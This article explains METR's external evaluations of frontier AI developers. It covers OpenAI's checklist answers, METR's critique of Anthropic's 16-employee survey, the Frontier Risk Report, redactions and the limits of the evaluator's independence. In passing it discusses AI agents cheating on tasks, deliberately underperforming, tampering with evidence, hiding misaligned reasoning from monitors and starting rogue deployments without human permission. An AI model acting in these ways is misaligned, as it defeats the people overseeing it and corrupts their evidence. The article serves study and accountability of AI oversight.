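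### OpenAI's answers to a checklist

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it had seen the model's full ability. OpenAI might have known a better way to run the model, or have trained it in a way that made its written reasoning misleading. METR couldn't investigate these possibilities (called "defeaters" in an assurance case) alone, so it wrote an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor its monitoring of the model's reasoning was misleading.

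The public never saw the exact questions and answers. Lucas Sato of METR said the published report left out details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. But without the exact wording, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had given a weaker assurance, such as "we know of no better method", or a stronger one, such as "we searched for a month and found no better method".

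METR disclosed more in November 2025, when it evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time METR published a summary of OpenAI's assertions, matched to the assumptions they supported.

| What OpenAI asserted | What this would rule out |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Test results that look reassuring only because of how OpenAI trained the model |
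| The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and the reasoning was probably as easy to monitor as METR would assume | A sudden jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or tamper with evidence |
| OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | A much better result that OpenAI had seen and METR had not |
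| OpenAI didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | Unexpectedly easy opportunities for the model to interfere with safety, security or evidence |
| Confidential information about the assumptions in METR's forecast | A forecast based on assumptions that OpenAI knew to be unreasonable |

METR assumed these statements were true and didn't independently verify any of them. Several are also open to interpretation. For example, a technique that improved performance by a third might not count as "drastic", and "some human oversight" could mean a careful review or a quick glance. The last row doesn't show the public what OpenAI said.

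METR could check other doubts itself. It estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, while removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change would have altered METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement.

The forecast was harder to check. Using aggressive assumptions, METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low to pose the two dangers it was studying. The projection assumed no major breakthrough. OpenAI would probably know about such a breakthrough long before METR did, so METR's conclusion about the next six months depended partly on how open OpenAI was about its plans.

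### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic gave METR a different task, which was to review Anthropic's own arguments. Its Risk Reports explain why it considers the risks from its models acceptable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered further questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) also received an unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. That text included five passages missing from the public version.

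The next review dealt with a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. The argument had three main steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it isn't close to fully automating AI research.
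2. AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either.
3. The risk from automated R&D is therefore very low for now.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* applies three separate tests to the main claims, so a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. The test for adequacy of information is whether the report explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities that Anthropic could easily clear up. The test for analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the report describes the strength of its evidence realistically. The test for agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

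Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company's case relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45 per cent, the results would have looked just as reassuring. METR therefore considered the question too coarse to support a high level of assurance. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

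Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no.

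METR found the sentence inaccurate and proposed a replacement. After the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent, and one did not answer directly. The correction concerns one employee, but it required information that was not in the public report.

The follow-up may also have introduced bias, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. They might have felt more pressure in a direct message than in a survey. METR saw summaries of these exchanges, not the messages themselves, and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Anthropic could have reduced the risk of bias by also questioning some of the other eleven.

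METR had several more objections:

- **Framing.** The survey told employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of Anthropic's safety levels. The table containing the crucial question also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged people to understate what the model could do.
- **Judgement.** People may be bad at estimating how AI affects their work. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.
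- **Partial automation.** AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. Progress might then speed up enormously without full automation, which was what Anthropic had tried to rule out.
- **The proxy.** METR thought AI research probably was an early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic hadn't argued for this explicitly.

METR's ratings for the three central claims show where it thought the argument was weak. They come from the updated review, which assumes that Anthropic corrects the sentence about the survey.

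| Claim | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

"Sufficient" in the second column means only that the report presents its evidence clearly. A clearly described survey can still be weak evidence. METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish the third claim, and said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had only that evidence.

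METR agreed because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. Much of this evidence became available only after the model's release, so although it supports the conclusion in May, Anthropic couldn't have used it to justify the same conclusion in February.

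The review took about two months. Anthropic shared its supporting document on 6 March, METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, and METR delivered two versions of the review on 27 April. One covered the report as Anthropic had published it. The other accounted for the changes METR expected, including adding the word "modest", which the report had left out when describing the improvements in the survey question. METR published both versions in May, so readers could see what Anthropic was changing because of the review.

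### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

Later that month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such a deployment very hard to stop.

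The assessment had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Through a questionnaire and other exchanges, it also supplied private information on the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.
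4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice and not for approval.

Some of the private information was technical. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies described their monitoring, reported incidents involving their own agents, and shared architectural details that affect how much a model depends on its written reasoning. They also said they hadn't intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, another assurance that an outsider can hardly check from the finished model.

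The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave silently for any reason. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its monitoring looked bad, the public would still have seen a report about four companies. Readers therefore don't know how many results are missing, which is also the problem when a developer can discard a failed test run.

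Companies could also redact or anonymise anything private about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this was subjective. It did not specifically note the removal of some details that supported its main claims.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report would be of little help to a bank or regulator trying to choose between the four developers.

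### More access and more redactions

METR's next engagement, in June 2026, was narrower. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with access to raw reasoning and a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims from the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire and shared incidents from its internal use of the model.

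The private information mattered because METR's time-horizon estimate for this model depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

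METR (2026) relied even more on the developer's evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access, half the minimum that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It published the result on 1 September and called it a preliminary assessment.

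METR also had staff working inside the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and an October report described a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found weaknesses that a questionnaire would probably have missed, because the companies didn't know about them.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company instead wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside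 auditors or evaluators.

In the largest engagement so far, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

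METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers have little chance of settling which figure is best because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

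Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would help a competitor. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

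A second review published the same day shows how a public report can omit uncertainty expressed in the private version. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

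METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and the public wording did little to convey that doubt.

### How independent were the reviews?

METR depends on frontier AI companies for access, and they have often had a say in what it publishes. It doesn't depend on them for money, since it is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from the companies' employees.

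| Engagement | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report |
| February Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the review, but did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval of the whole report, but companies could withhold private information or leave silently |
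| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies blocked three of the critical ones. Readers would see seven reviews, six of them favourable, and would think better of the companies than METR does.

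Some evidence counts against this worry. METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February report even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was happening, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. The companies tolerated some criticism in these cases, but neither case tested what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

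METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still thinks that such arrangements are useful for working out how outside evaluation should operate, and that developers can reasonably check reports for trade secrets.

Confidentiality agreements have a legitimate purpose. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. An agreement that covers only specific secrets, and lets the evaluator disclose every important redaction, protects the company while keeping much less from the reader than a general veto would. The November terms came close to such an agreement.

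Someone other than management could also commission the review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR therefore conducted its review under an arrangement with the company. Under the AI Assurance Levels, engagements that take a company's statements largely on trust rank lowest, however careful the evaluator is.

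### What METR now wants developers to share

METR's latest proposal describes the evidence about loss of control that it thinks the public needs, and how developers could work with METR to produce it. It covers three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what has gone wrong with the developer's AI agents internally, and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.
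- **Acceleration of AI research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

All three subjects in the proposal concern what happens inside the company, so testing a finished model can't settle them. METR had noted this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't establish whether future models were really behaving better or only getting past the monitoring. The proposal has no legal force, so a developer can refuse it entirely or agree to only one subject.

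Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, thinks more access won't be enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. The February review illustrates her point. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low", but its survey asked whether the chance was below 50 per cent. METR suggested that an answer below 1 per cent would be closer to what "very low" means.
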